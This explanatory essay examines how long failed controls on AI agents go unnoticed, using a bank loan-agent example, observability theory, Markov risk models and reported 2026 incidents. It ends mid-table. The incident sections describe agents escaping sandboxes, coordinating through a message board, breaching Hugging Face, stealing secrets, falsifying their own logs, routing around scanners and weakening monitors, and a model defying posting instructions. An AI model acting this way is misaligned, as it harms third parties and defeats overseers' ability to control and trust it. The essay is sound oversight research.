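# Whether operators can see the controls on AI agents fail: dynamic resistance and governance observability

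## What it means to see a control fail

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling other programs and changing things outside itself. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent works for minutes or days, adjusting its plan as results come in. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) includes in its definition that agents work with "only limited or intermittent human oversight". Companies therefore place controls on their agents, such as permissions, filters, approval steps and a way to stop the agent. These controls consist of software and office routines, both of which can fail. When a control fails while the agent keeps running, the people responsible may find out within minutes, or only when an injured customer tells them.

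### A bank's loan agent

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) models a bank that uses an agent to process loan documents. The agent takes in documents, calls tools, runs policy checks and communicates with customers. The AI model inside it only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send a letter itself. When an applicant uploads pay slips and a tax return, a program around the model, called the harness, gives the model the documents, its instructions and a list of tools. The model writes out a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, and the harness carries it out and returns the result. According to Modular's *Agent harnesses*, a handbook page for developers, the harness also determines whether to prompt the model again or stop. Cloudflare, which hosts agents on its network, lists approval flows among a harness's usual responsibilities.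 A good part of what restrains the bank's agent is therefore in the harness, and an engineer can remove it by accident without changing the model.

A control is any measure meant to prevent, detect, limit or reverse harmful actions by the agent. The bank has several. The agent's account can read loan files but cannot move money. A loan officer approves every refusal. A filter checks each outgoing letter and blocks any that contains another customer's data. A monitor, which is a program and often an AI model itself, checks the agent's activity and flags or pauses anything that looks wrong. A switch can suspend the agent.

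The filter will matter most in what follows. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, describes how such a filter, or guardrail, can work. The guardrail intercepts each proposed tool call, along with its arguments and the agent's current plan, before the harness executes it. It then passes the call, blocks it, or sends back a correction so the agent can try again. If the agent uses up its retries, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and sends a human an alert with the full history.

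The operator is the bank, including the engineers, loan officers and compliance staff who run the agent and can intervene. (Gardhouse and colleagues, writing about EU law, use the term "deployers", whom the law distinguishes from the companies that provide the model.) A governance body, such as the bank's board, its outside auditor or the banking supervisor, oversees the operator without running the agent. Most of what it knows comes from what the operator has recorded and passed on.

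Safety engineers would draw this as a loop. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a hazard analysis method from safety-critical industries, in which a controller acts on a process through actuators and learns about it through sensors. Here the bank's staff are the controller, the agent in its harness is the process, the permissions and the off switch are the actuators, and the logs and alerts are the sensors. The staff act on a mental picture of the agent. If the sensors send wrong, late or missing feedback, that picture no longer matches the agent, and even conscientious staff will do the wrong thing or nothing.

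### Three questions behind one dashboard

The bank's operations team has a dashboard that shows the number of letters sent, the number blocked, the filter's response time and a green light for each service. Someone who sees only green lights and concludes that all is well is answering three separate questions at once: whether the agent is behaving, whether the control is working, and whether anyone would know if the control were not working.

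The first two are independent of each other, which is easiest to see by writing out the combinations for the letter filter:

| The agent's letters | The filter | What the dashboard shows |
|---|---|---|
| All proper | Working | No blocks |
| All proper | Dead | No blocks |
| Some improper | Working | Blocks |
| Some improper | Dead | No blocks |

In three of the four combinations, the operator's screen shows no blocks. If the agent writes only proper letters for a month, the block count is the same whether or not the filter works, and no customer is harmed in either case.

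A run of days without a block is only weak evidence that the filter has failed. Suppose the bank believes there is a 10% chance that last week's update disabled the filter. Suppose also that the agent writes an improper letter on one day in a hundred, and that a working filter catches every one. After a week without a block, the chance that the filter is disabled rises from 10% to about 10.7%. After a hundred days it is about 23%, because a working filter would probably have caught something by then. In practice the bank does not know how often the agent writes improper letters, so it cannot tell from the block count whether the filter has failed or the agent is behaving better than expected.

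A status indicator showing that a guardrail is running does not help much either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail built for production use, points out that guardrail failures are often semantic, meaning that the service is up and responds on time but misclassifies its input. The paper also warns against treating allow and block rates as error rates. A filter that blocks 2% of messages may be blocking the wrong 2%, and checking this requires a sample of messages that someone has independently labeled with the correct verdict.

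A control can also become inadequate without changing. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic, the AI company, had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money. A later trial in the company's offices, with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, went much better. That oversight seemed sufficient until the same system was installed at the Wall Street Journal, where, with different users, it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The term "control failure" therefore has to cover a control that is missing or inactive, one that the agent has got round, and one that no longer has its intended effect, whether or not harm has followed.

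Whether anyone would notice a failed control depends partly on how it fails. If the filter crashes and the harness sends letters unchecked, the control has failed open, and the only visible change is that no letters are blocked. If the harness instead holds all letters until the filter returns, the control has failed closed, and within an hour somebody will ask why no mail is going out. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, calls for failing closed or escalating to a person whenever authority is absent or audit evidence is incomplete. This addresses silent failures, but only those the harness can recognise. A filter that uses last year's list of forbidden content keeps running, so the harness has no crash to respond to.

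Seeing a control fail also depends on people. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists ways in which monitoring fails while the model and its infrastructure work properly: nobody configured an alert for the problem, nobody wrote down how to respond, or the alert reached the wrong team or no team. Its example, a composite of several company deployments, is a system whose outputs grew steadily longer, which slowed the service and filled storage. There was no alert for output length, and the team noticed the problem three weeks later while reviewing a backlog of support tickets. Alerts can also be removed or filtered after they fire, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends treating the alert stream as part of the audit trail, where overseers can see such changes.

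Long quiet periods make matters worse because people take them as a sign of safety. Barrett and colleagues describe organisations that relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, even though that period may have been luck. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one production agent system, states the underlying problem: "an unvalidated guard is indistinguishable from a vacuous one". It recommends deliberately doing what the guard forbids, checking whether the guard fires, and then undoing the change.

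### Control failure, detection, intervention, harm

Suppose an engineer's update disconnects the letter filter at 09:00 on Monday. At 11:00 on Wednesday, a compliance officer notices that the log contains no filter verdicts since Monday, and at 11:20 she suspends outgoing mail. If she had not, the agent would have sent one applicant another applicant's income details at 15:00 on Thursday.

Those are the four moments on which everything else depends: control failure ($t_F$), detection ($t_D$), intervention ($t_I$) and harm ($t_H$). The detection delay, $t_D - t_F$, is 50 hours. The lead time, $t_H - t_D$, is 28 hours. The officer needed 20 minutes. If $r$ is the time that an effective intervention takes, the operator has seen the failure "as it happens" when

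$$t_D + r < t_H,$$

that is, when detection comes early enough to intervene before harm. Fifty hours sounds slow, and by this standard it was fast enough. Move the bad letter to Tuesday afternoon and the same officer, with the same delay, is investigating an incident.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot monitoring, defines lead time in the same way, as the interval between an alarm and a specified failure event, and adds that the figure is meaningful only when both events are identifiable. This makes success hard to measure, because when an intervention works, the harm never occurs and has no date. The survey also notes that an alarm is not false merely because somebody acted on it and prevented the failure.

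It can also be hard to date the moment a control fails. A disconnected filter has a timestamp, but there is none for a filter that grows less suitable month by month as the bank adds loan products it was never written for. Barrett and colleagues stress that a control system may stop being adequate well before any loss. They distinguish a hazard, which is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under bad enough conditions, from the loss, which is the harm itself. By this definition, the bank's disconnected filter was a hazard from Monday morning.

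Detection has to mean that someone able to act has learned of the failure, so an alert in an unread inbox does not count. If harm can follow a control failure within seconds, human detection will not satisfy the inequality. Barrett and colleagues list this difference in speed between people and AI systems as one way of losing control, because a controller who cannot react in time has to predict, and predictions about a complex, fast system may be poor.

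### Two meanings of observability

Engineers use the word "observability" in two senses, and confusing them makes the bank's position look better than it is. The older sense comes from control theory, where Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. A system is observable if its internal state can be worked out from its outputs. The state is the minimum information about the past that suffices to predict how the past will affect the future; the outputs are whatever one can measure directly. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, treats systems of the form

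$$\frac{dx}{dt} = Fx + Gu, \qquad y = Hx,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the inputs, $y$ the outputs, and $F$, $G$ and $H$ are matrices. Such a system is completely observable if no choice of coordinates splits the state variables into two groups of which one affects neither the other group nor the outputs. When the matrices are constant and there are $n$ state variables, this comes down to a test: the matrix $[H',\, F'H',\, \dots,\, (F')^{n-1}H']$, with primes for transposes, must have rank $n$. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, puts the failing case more plainly. An unobservable system has modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the available outputs.

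An example adapted from Gilbert shows how easily this happens. Two identical filters share the bank's outgoing mail, with $x_1$ letters waiting at the first and $x_2$ at the second. Both queues clear at the same rate, and the dashboard shows only the total, $x_1 + x_2$. In suitable units of time, $F$ is minus the identity matrix and $H = [1 \;\; 1]$. The test matrix then has the columns $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, so its rank is 1, but observability requires a rank of 2. A total of forty could mean twenty letters at each filter, or forty at one and none at the other, and an operator can't tell which by watching the total for longer. The system would be observable if each filter had its own counter.

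Kalman's main theorem shows more generally that experiments relating inputs to outputs identify only the part of a system that is both controllable and observable. More data of the same kind will not reveal the rest, so the bank needs a different measurement. The hidden part is not safe to ignore, since Gilbert warns that unobserved variables can grow until they physically damage the system.

This mathematics does not apply directly to an agent, because it concerns linear systems and a language model does not come with an $F$ and an $H$. But we can still ask whether two different internal conditions, one safe and one unsafe, could produce the same outputs.

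In software engineering, "observability" has come to mean, in daily use, telemetry, the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, which introduces a toolkit for producing telemetry, describes three kinds. Logs are timestamped messages. Metrics are numerical measurements aggregated over time, such as an error rate. Traces follow a single request through all the services that handle it. OpenTelemetry defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs, which is close to Kalman's aim. But installing the tools does not by itself provide that ability, because developers choose what the code emits, usually with slowness and crashes in mind.

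Suppose the bank's filter loads its rules from a file, and one morning the file is empty. The filter compares every letter with no rules and logs "passed" each time. The bank may hold millions of log lines and a complete trace of every letter, but on a day when all the letters are proper, those records are identical to the ones a working filter would have left. Logging the number of rules loaded would distinguish the two cases. Persona Guardrail's telemetry includes something similar, the version of the policy behind each decision, but a version number doesn't show whether the policy itself is bad. Karim and colleagues make a similar point about their loan agent, where weak logging, broken chains of explanation or gaps in what reviewers can trace may leave the system in a degraded state that is hard to observe.

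The terms "dynamic resistance" and "governance observability" come from that July 2026 paper by Karim and colleagues, which defines them within a Markov model, a description of a system as moving between states at given rates. Dynamic resistance, $K$, is the chance of catastrophe within a set time without the controls divided by the chance with them. Governance observability is the extent to which overseers can see a system's degraded states. The model measures the lack of observability as the time the system spends in degraded but not yet catastrophic states that nobody can observe.

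## How long real control failures went unseen

Measuring how long a system stays degraded and unobserved would require a list of real control failures, with the dates each one occurred and was detected. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had got past controls, but most of the public accounts lack at least one of those dates.

The shortest case became public in March. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which relays reporting by The Information, an engineer at Meta asked a technical question on an internal forum and a colleague had an AI agent analyse it. The agent posted a flawed answer without permission. An employee followed it, and for over two hours engineers could access large amounts of company data they were not authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident and gave it the second-highest of its internal severity ratings. OECD's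 *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), an incident-database entry dated 18 March with a machine-written summary, also puts the duration at about two hours. This is how long the data was exposed, so if the exposure ended because someone noticed and closed the access, the detection delay was two hours minus the time the fix took. Neither account identifies who noticed.

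Reports of other cases give even less detail. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reported in September that an OpenAI agent had got past the controls on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached non-public files, though no patient records turned up among them. Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, traced misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic back to April and dated the company's disclosure to 30 July. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported on 10 September that Anthropic had found a fourth case of a model entering outside systems without authorisation.

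The table sets these beside four entries from OpenAI, which has published much more detail. All dates are in 2026.

| Incident | Control failure began | Operator learned of it | Who noticed first | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: internal data exposed after an agent's advice | Unknown | Unknown, probably within two hours | Unknown | By 18 March, through the press |
| OpenAI: agents in training runs reach the internet | 26 May | Around the same time | An internal team | August |
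| OpenAI: agents in security tests reach the internet again after repairs | 8 July | 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | 21 July |
| OpenAI: agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: long-running model acts outside its sandbox | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, during monitored use | 20 July |
| OpenAI: agent on the Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By September |
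| Anthropic: three organisations breached during tests | April | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | By 10 September |

Only three rows have both dates, and those three are stages of a single episode at a single company.

### The signals before the Hugging Face break-in

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep them away from the internet and from one another. They could reach only a few services, including Artifactory, a server from which they installed software packages. Many agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, and they went looking for a way to cheat.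 Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, gives the sequence of events, much of it to the minute. On 12 May an agent left a message on the package server asking other agents for a missing file, and the server gradually became a message board. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around that time an internal team saw the message board and the disallowed internet access.

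On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research environment. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

The agents' traffic then caused an outage on the server late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline, revoked credentials, fixed the weaknesses they had identified and brought up a rebuilt version. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. The leaders handling the incident did not know what the internal team had seen in May or understand what the communication between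 agents meant. Security tests resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again by a different route.

On 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to get out, but the agent then found a way round them. Anyone counting blocks that evening would have seen evidence that the control worked at about the time it stopped being effective. The bank in the earlier example was in a better position, because its dead filter produced no blocks to suggest it was working.

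The break-in ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it, cut it off and announced it publicly on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged odd activity involving the package server's accounts. The agents had by then turned to OpenAI's own systems, and this second campaign triggered the alert. While responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator rights over a research cluster. The responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

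OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, partly by luck. It found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up, which Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls his favourite detail of the affair. It is unclear when OpenAI would have found out about the attack if the agents had left its own infrastructure alone. It might have learned from Hugging Face, whose investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server.

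The detection delay depends on which failure is measured and what counts as detecting it. The delay was eleven and a half days for the second loss of network isolation, from 8 July to the alert on 19 July. It was about nine days for the break-in, from the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials to the day OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. For the first loss of isolation, on 26 May, the delay may have been very short if the internal team's observation counts as detection. It was 32 days if detection is dated to the on-call responders' involvement on 27 June, and 54 days if it is dated to the 19 July alert, after which OpenAI stopped the tests.

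On 19 July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours to get from an alert to stopping runs. The responders of 27 June had two weeks to intervene before the first harm to Hugging Face. They saw what the agents were doing but did not prevent the harm, because they did not judge the behaviour serious enough to stop a test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. Better sensors help only with missed signs, not with a failure to act on signs already seen.

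OpenAI does not give the responders' reasons. One plausible reason is that they expected signs of hacking, since hacking is the task in ExploitGym. The message board should have concerned them more, because OpenAI meant these agents to work alone. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the July break-in, which depended on a different flaw. But the model behind the break-in had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet access were open, so a closer look in June might have affected more than one test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

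### The monitor that was pointed elsewhere

OpenAI already had a kind of monitor suited to this behaviour, which reads a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. But OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on its employees' use of coding agents, and much less on research workloads such as training runs and evaluations. The agents' reasoning contained plenty that the monitor could have flagged. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" while attacking Hugging Face.

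OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the page would have come within about two days of the agents' return to the internet and given responders several times as long as they needed on 19 July. The claim should be treated with caution because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this type of behaviour, so the incident is an easy test for any monitor that benefited. No outside check of the result has been published. A page would also have relied on people to act on it, as the alert of 27 June did.

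The test also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts around its products, because the company wanted to measure the model's full ability. These safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, which OpenAI says would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. They surely would have, but ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks, so they would have flagged honest runs too, and a responder could not have used them to tell a break-out from an ordinary attempt at the test. A second model that reviews risky actions before the harness carries them out looks more useful. In preliminary experiments on records from the incident, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Replays of past incidents have weaknesses as evidence, but this one at least concerns what the agents did and not merely the subject of the test.

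### Reading the records afterwards

The account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI, not from the independent investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR states that, except where noted, the removals did not matter to its conclusions. The agreed questions concerned the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. They excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, the events of May and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure.

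Within that scope the volume of material was enormous. OpenAI supplied about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which the investigators reduced to more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents had written them, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. The investigators also had some 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions, and often many millions of tokens long. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

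If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. A model could read the same text in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators. So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits.

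METR reports that the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were hard to follow and often obscured the important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators did not realise for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so one described a deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice for reading the transcripts because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied, but is not confident it would have caught a lie.

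The records also had gaps. For their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a set chosen by a broader criterion, contact with the message board, and the additional data led them to substantially expand and revise their report. To check how complete the final set was, they tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it because many had pieces missing. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. In about 7% of transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions.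 The cases METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones.

People did all this reading after the event, when they knew which server, fortnight and victim to look at. An operator trying to notice the same failure live has the same large volume of text and none of those clues. Most of the records were there on 11 July, but OpenAI had nothing reading them. METR's experience suggests that even a capable AI reader needs a good deal of checking.

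### Failures that the tests had missed

In another case, OpenAI caught the problem without help from a victim. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI evaluated the model before giving a limited group of employees monitored access. The model then did things the evaluations had not picked up, and OpenAI paused access.

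The evaluations dated from a time when models were less persistent. When the sandbox blocked an earlier model, it would typically stop and return to the user, so a short test was enough to show its behavior. The new model often kept trying. In one internal exercise on training small language models quickly, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. It instead followed the exercise's public instructions, which asked for results on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work, so a half-hour test would have missed the violation.

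A second weakness was that the controls judged actions one at a time. On another occasion, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential. The model got past the scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone, and it stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning. OpenAI has since added a monitor that considers the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI then reran a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

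OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with revealing the failures. This is reasonable, since a pause is less disruptive with few users and real work lasts longer than a test. But we can't tell from the account how quickly anyone noticed, because it gives no start dates, no detection dates, and no indication of whether a program or a person saw each problem first. In the GitHub case, the evidence was on a public website. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but too late to reverse its effect. Other participants had already seen it and built on it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

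On 20 July, OpenAI also reported that it had observed no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging to the extent that the new monitor would have detected one. The same day, the company's responders were discovering what a different set of runs had done to Hugging Face the week before.

Monitoring can itself be the control that fails. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* describes two internal cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In both, agents left monitoring weakened and nothing automatically stopped the run.

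### What can be inferred from the dates

The table above includes only failures that someone detected. Failures that nobody has found have the longest delays, so the average of the delays in the table, a week or two, understates how long operators need to see a control fail.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hundred controls fail on the same day, and that the time until someone notices follows an exponential distribution, meaning that the chance of discovery is the same every day, with a mean of $\mu$ days. After $w$ days a researcher collects every failure found so far. The average delay in that collection will be

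$$E[D \mid D \le w] = \mu - \frac{w}{e^{w/\mu}-1}.$$

If the true mean delay is 100 days and the researcher looks after 90, she will see 59 of 100 failures, with an average delay of 38 days. If the controls were ten times harder to watch, so that the true mean was 1,000 days, she would see about 9 failures, with an average delay of 44 days. The average would barely change, but the number of undiscovered failures, which she cannot count, would rise from 41 to about 91. However bad detection becomes, the average she computes will never exceed 45 days, half the period she has been looking.

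The 2026 incidents have the same defect. A control that failed in September can appear in an October table only if somebody found the failure within weeks. But published cases could also overstate the average time failures went unseen, at least for some kinds of failure. Long failures have more chances to be discovered and make better news stories, and companies that search old records after one incident turn up earlier ones. When OpenAI searched its logs, the earliest stray file it found from the agents on the package server dated from 20 April, three weeks before the first message. There may be earlier ones. The number of failures can only be too low. To estimate the share that is missing, an operator would need failures it knew about by other means, such as ones it had caused on purpose.

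Most of the detailed evidence also comes from laboratories, so it may not apply well to, for example, a bank that uses a loan agent. The Hugging Face agents were taking a hacking test with product safeguards switched off, and many had impossible tasks and very large reasoning budgets. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions of its commercial products. This suggests that such failures are much rarer in ordinary use, but not that operators would see them sooner. OpenAI had security monitoring, responders on call and the people who built the model, and most companies that deploy agents have less of all three. The Meta case arose in everyday office work and lasted two hours, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and its detection time is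 unknown.

Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security, keeps a larger collection. Its ledger, described in IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, lists 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators did not intend. The median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days. Hal Lonas, technology chief of the identity-verification firm Trulioo, told IT Brew that this was so long it "might as well be two years".

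The 70 days, however, include both the time the company took to discover the failure and the time it then took to disclose it. A company that spots a failure in an hour and discloses it ten weeks later gets the same entry as one that takes ten weeks to spot it and discloses it that day, though only the first had working observability. A legal duty to report could shorten the delay in disclosure without speeding up discovery. Outsiders can't separate the two periods when disclosures contain so little detail. Manifold found that fewer than a quarter of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

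The length of the delay depends on which event starts the count. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face affair on 21 July, which was 10 days after the break-in began, 13 after agents regained internet access, 56 after they first had it, 70 after the first message on the board and 92 after the first stray file. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July complicates the count further, because it came three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. During those three days, anyone who had read the notice knew about the harm, but OpenAI, which had also read it, did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

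## A model of control strength and unseen time

The harm an unseen control failure can do depends on how fast the agent makes mistakes. If a letter filter stops working for a week, it matters little when the agent writes one improper letter a year, but a great deal when it writes one an hour. Karim and colleagues combine the speeds of harm and detection in one mathematical model, from which they derive $K$, the strength of the controls, and $R_{gov}$, the unseen time.

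Security researchers have used models of this kind since the early 2000s. Goševa-Popstojanova, Wang and colleagues, in *Characterizing Intrusion Tolerant Systems Using a State Transition Model*, focused on the services that need protection because intrusion detection research had concentrated on known, well-defined attacks. Madan, Goševa-Popstojanova and colleagues (2004), in *A method for modeling and quantifying the security attributes*, argued for treating security as a quality of service equal to the others. The newer model applies a similar approach to agents and adds observability.

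### Following one failure through the system

Karim and colleagues start with how a single failure spreads. Their scheme, CPSAINT, divides any agent system into seven layers: physical equipment (P), sensing (S), data (D), computing and decision logic (C), actions with outside effects (A), the environment (E) and timing (T). In a software agent, S covers the interfaces and message queues that bring in information, and E covers customers, regulators and the people who oversee the agent. A layer can fail through corruption, delay, omission, replay of old material, or "coupling abuse". The paper does not define the last term, which seems to mean misuse of a connection between two parts.

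A failure path lists the layers in the order in which the trouble reaches them, with the kind of failure in each. For the loan agent, the path is

$$\pi_{\text{fa}} = [(D,\text{corruption}),\ (C,\text{corruption}),\ (T,\text{delay}),\ (E,\text{coupling abuse})].$$

For example, an applicant might upload a pay slip containing hidden instructions. The instructions corrupt the agent's data and then its decisions, the human review comes too late, and the error affects the bank's dealings with customers. The paper's other case is a warehouse robot that combines sensor readings with planning software to avoid collisions. A false reading corrupts the robot's data, its planning slows down, and it misses the deadline for stopping and moves unsafely.

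The choice of path determines which controls count. If the bank adds a second lock to its payments account, the result for the loan path stays the same, because the failure never passes through that account. This excludes irrelevant controls, but it also means that each result covers only a path somebody thought of. When OpenAI closed the route its agents had used to reach the internet in the summer of 2026, the agents found another within two days, so an analyst would have needed to list both routes.

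### A chain with three states

For the chosen path, the model describes the system as a continuous-time Markov chain, which consists of the states the system can be in and a rate for each possible move between them. If the rate from state $i$ to state $j$ is $q_{ij}$ per hour, the chance of that move in the next very short time $dt$ is $q_{ij}\,dt$. A move can happen at any moment, and its chance depends only on the present state, not on how the system got there or how long it has been there. Some states, including catastrophe, are absorbing, which means that the system never leaves them.

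Three states are enough to show how such a chain works. Suppose the bank's letter filter has just failed and nobody knows. Someone detects the failure at rate $d$, or an improper letter causes harm at rate $h$, whichever happens first. Assume for now that detection ends the danger at once. If $p(t)$ is the probability that the failure is still unseen and still harmless at time $t$, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -(d+h)\,p, \qquad p(0)=1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(t)=e^{-(d+h)t}.$$

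The chance that detection comes first is the detection rate added up over all the time the failure might still be unseen, and the mean unseen time is the area under $p(t)$:

$$P(\text{detection first})=\int_0^\infty d\,e^{-(d+h)t}\,dt=\frac{d}{d+h}, \qquad \text{mean unseen time}=\int_0^\infty e^{-(d+h)t}\,dt=\frac{1}{d+h}.$$

Let $h$ be 0.5 per hour, so that harm takes two hours on average. If $d$ is 2 per hour, so that detection takes half an hour on average, the bank finds the failure before harm 80% of the time, and the mean unseen time is 24 minutes. If detection takes a day on average, the bank finds the failure before harm only about 8% of the time. The mean unseen time is then 1 hour 51 minutes, far less than a day, because harm usually ends the unseen period before the bank detects the failure.

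Constant rates are a strong assumption. Suppose a compliance officer inspects the filter once every 24 hours and the filter fails at a random time between inspections. She finds the failure after 12 hours on average, and has an 8.3% chance of finding it before harm. A constant detection rate with the same 12-hour average gives a 14.3% chance, because it makes discovery in the first few minutes twice as likely as the inspection schedule does. The chain would therefore overestimate the chance of finding a failure before harm for an operator that relies on scheduled reviews.

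### The full set of states

Karim and colleagues use six operating conditions: safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered and catastrophic. Each can be observable or unobservable. The matrix $Q$ contains the rates of moving between all these states, and the probabilities of being in each state at time $t$ are $p(0)\,e^{Qt}$. This is the same exponential as in the small example, with a matrix in place of a single number.

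Six conditions, each either observable or unobservable, should make twelve states, but the paper gives a total of ten. Its text does not explain the difference, and it leaves the structure of $Q$ and the values of the rates to accompanying code. Ten would be right if observability applied only to the four conditions between safe and catastrophic, or if the chain left out two combinations as impossible, such as a failure that is detected but unobservable. These are guesses, but the choice between them could affect the results, because leaving out a degraded, unobservable state would remove any time the system might spend in it from the unseen total.

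Separate states for "detected" and "contained" make the model more realistic than the three-state example. In the earlier disconnected filter example, the compliance officer needed 20 minutes to suspend the mail. If containment takes that long on average, its rate is 3 an hour, and after detection harm still occurs before containment with probability $0.5/3.5$. With $d=2$ and $h=0.5$, the total chance of harm rises from 20% to about 31%. The extra 11 points are the chance that harm occurs while the officer knows about the failure and is working on it.

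### How much the controls reduce catastrophe

The model's measure of control strength is a ratio. Let $P_F(\tau,u)$ be the chance that the system has reached catastrophe by the end of a chosen period $\tau$, the horizon, under a set of controls $u$. With $u_0$ standing for the baseline without those controls,

$$K(\tau,u)=\frac{P_F(\tau,u_0)}{P_F(\tau,u)}.$$

A $K$ of 2 means the controls halve the chance of catastrophe, a $K$ of 1 means they make no difference, and a $K$ below 1 means they make catastrophe more likely. Karim and colleagues say the factors for independent controls can be multiplied as an approximation, but warn that overlapping controls need a joint model. Suppose the bank's filter and its monitor each stop half of all improper letters. If their mistakes are unrelated, a quarter of the improper letters get through and $K$ is 4. If both run on the same AI model and miss the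 same letters, half get through and $K$ is 2.

Here are the paper's results for its two cases. The baseline row, which the paper does not include, is $K$ times the probability with controls.

| | Warehouse robot | Loan agent |
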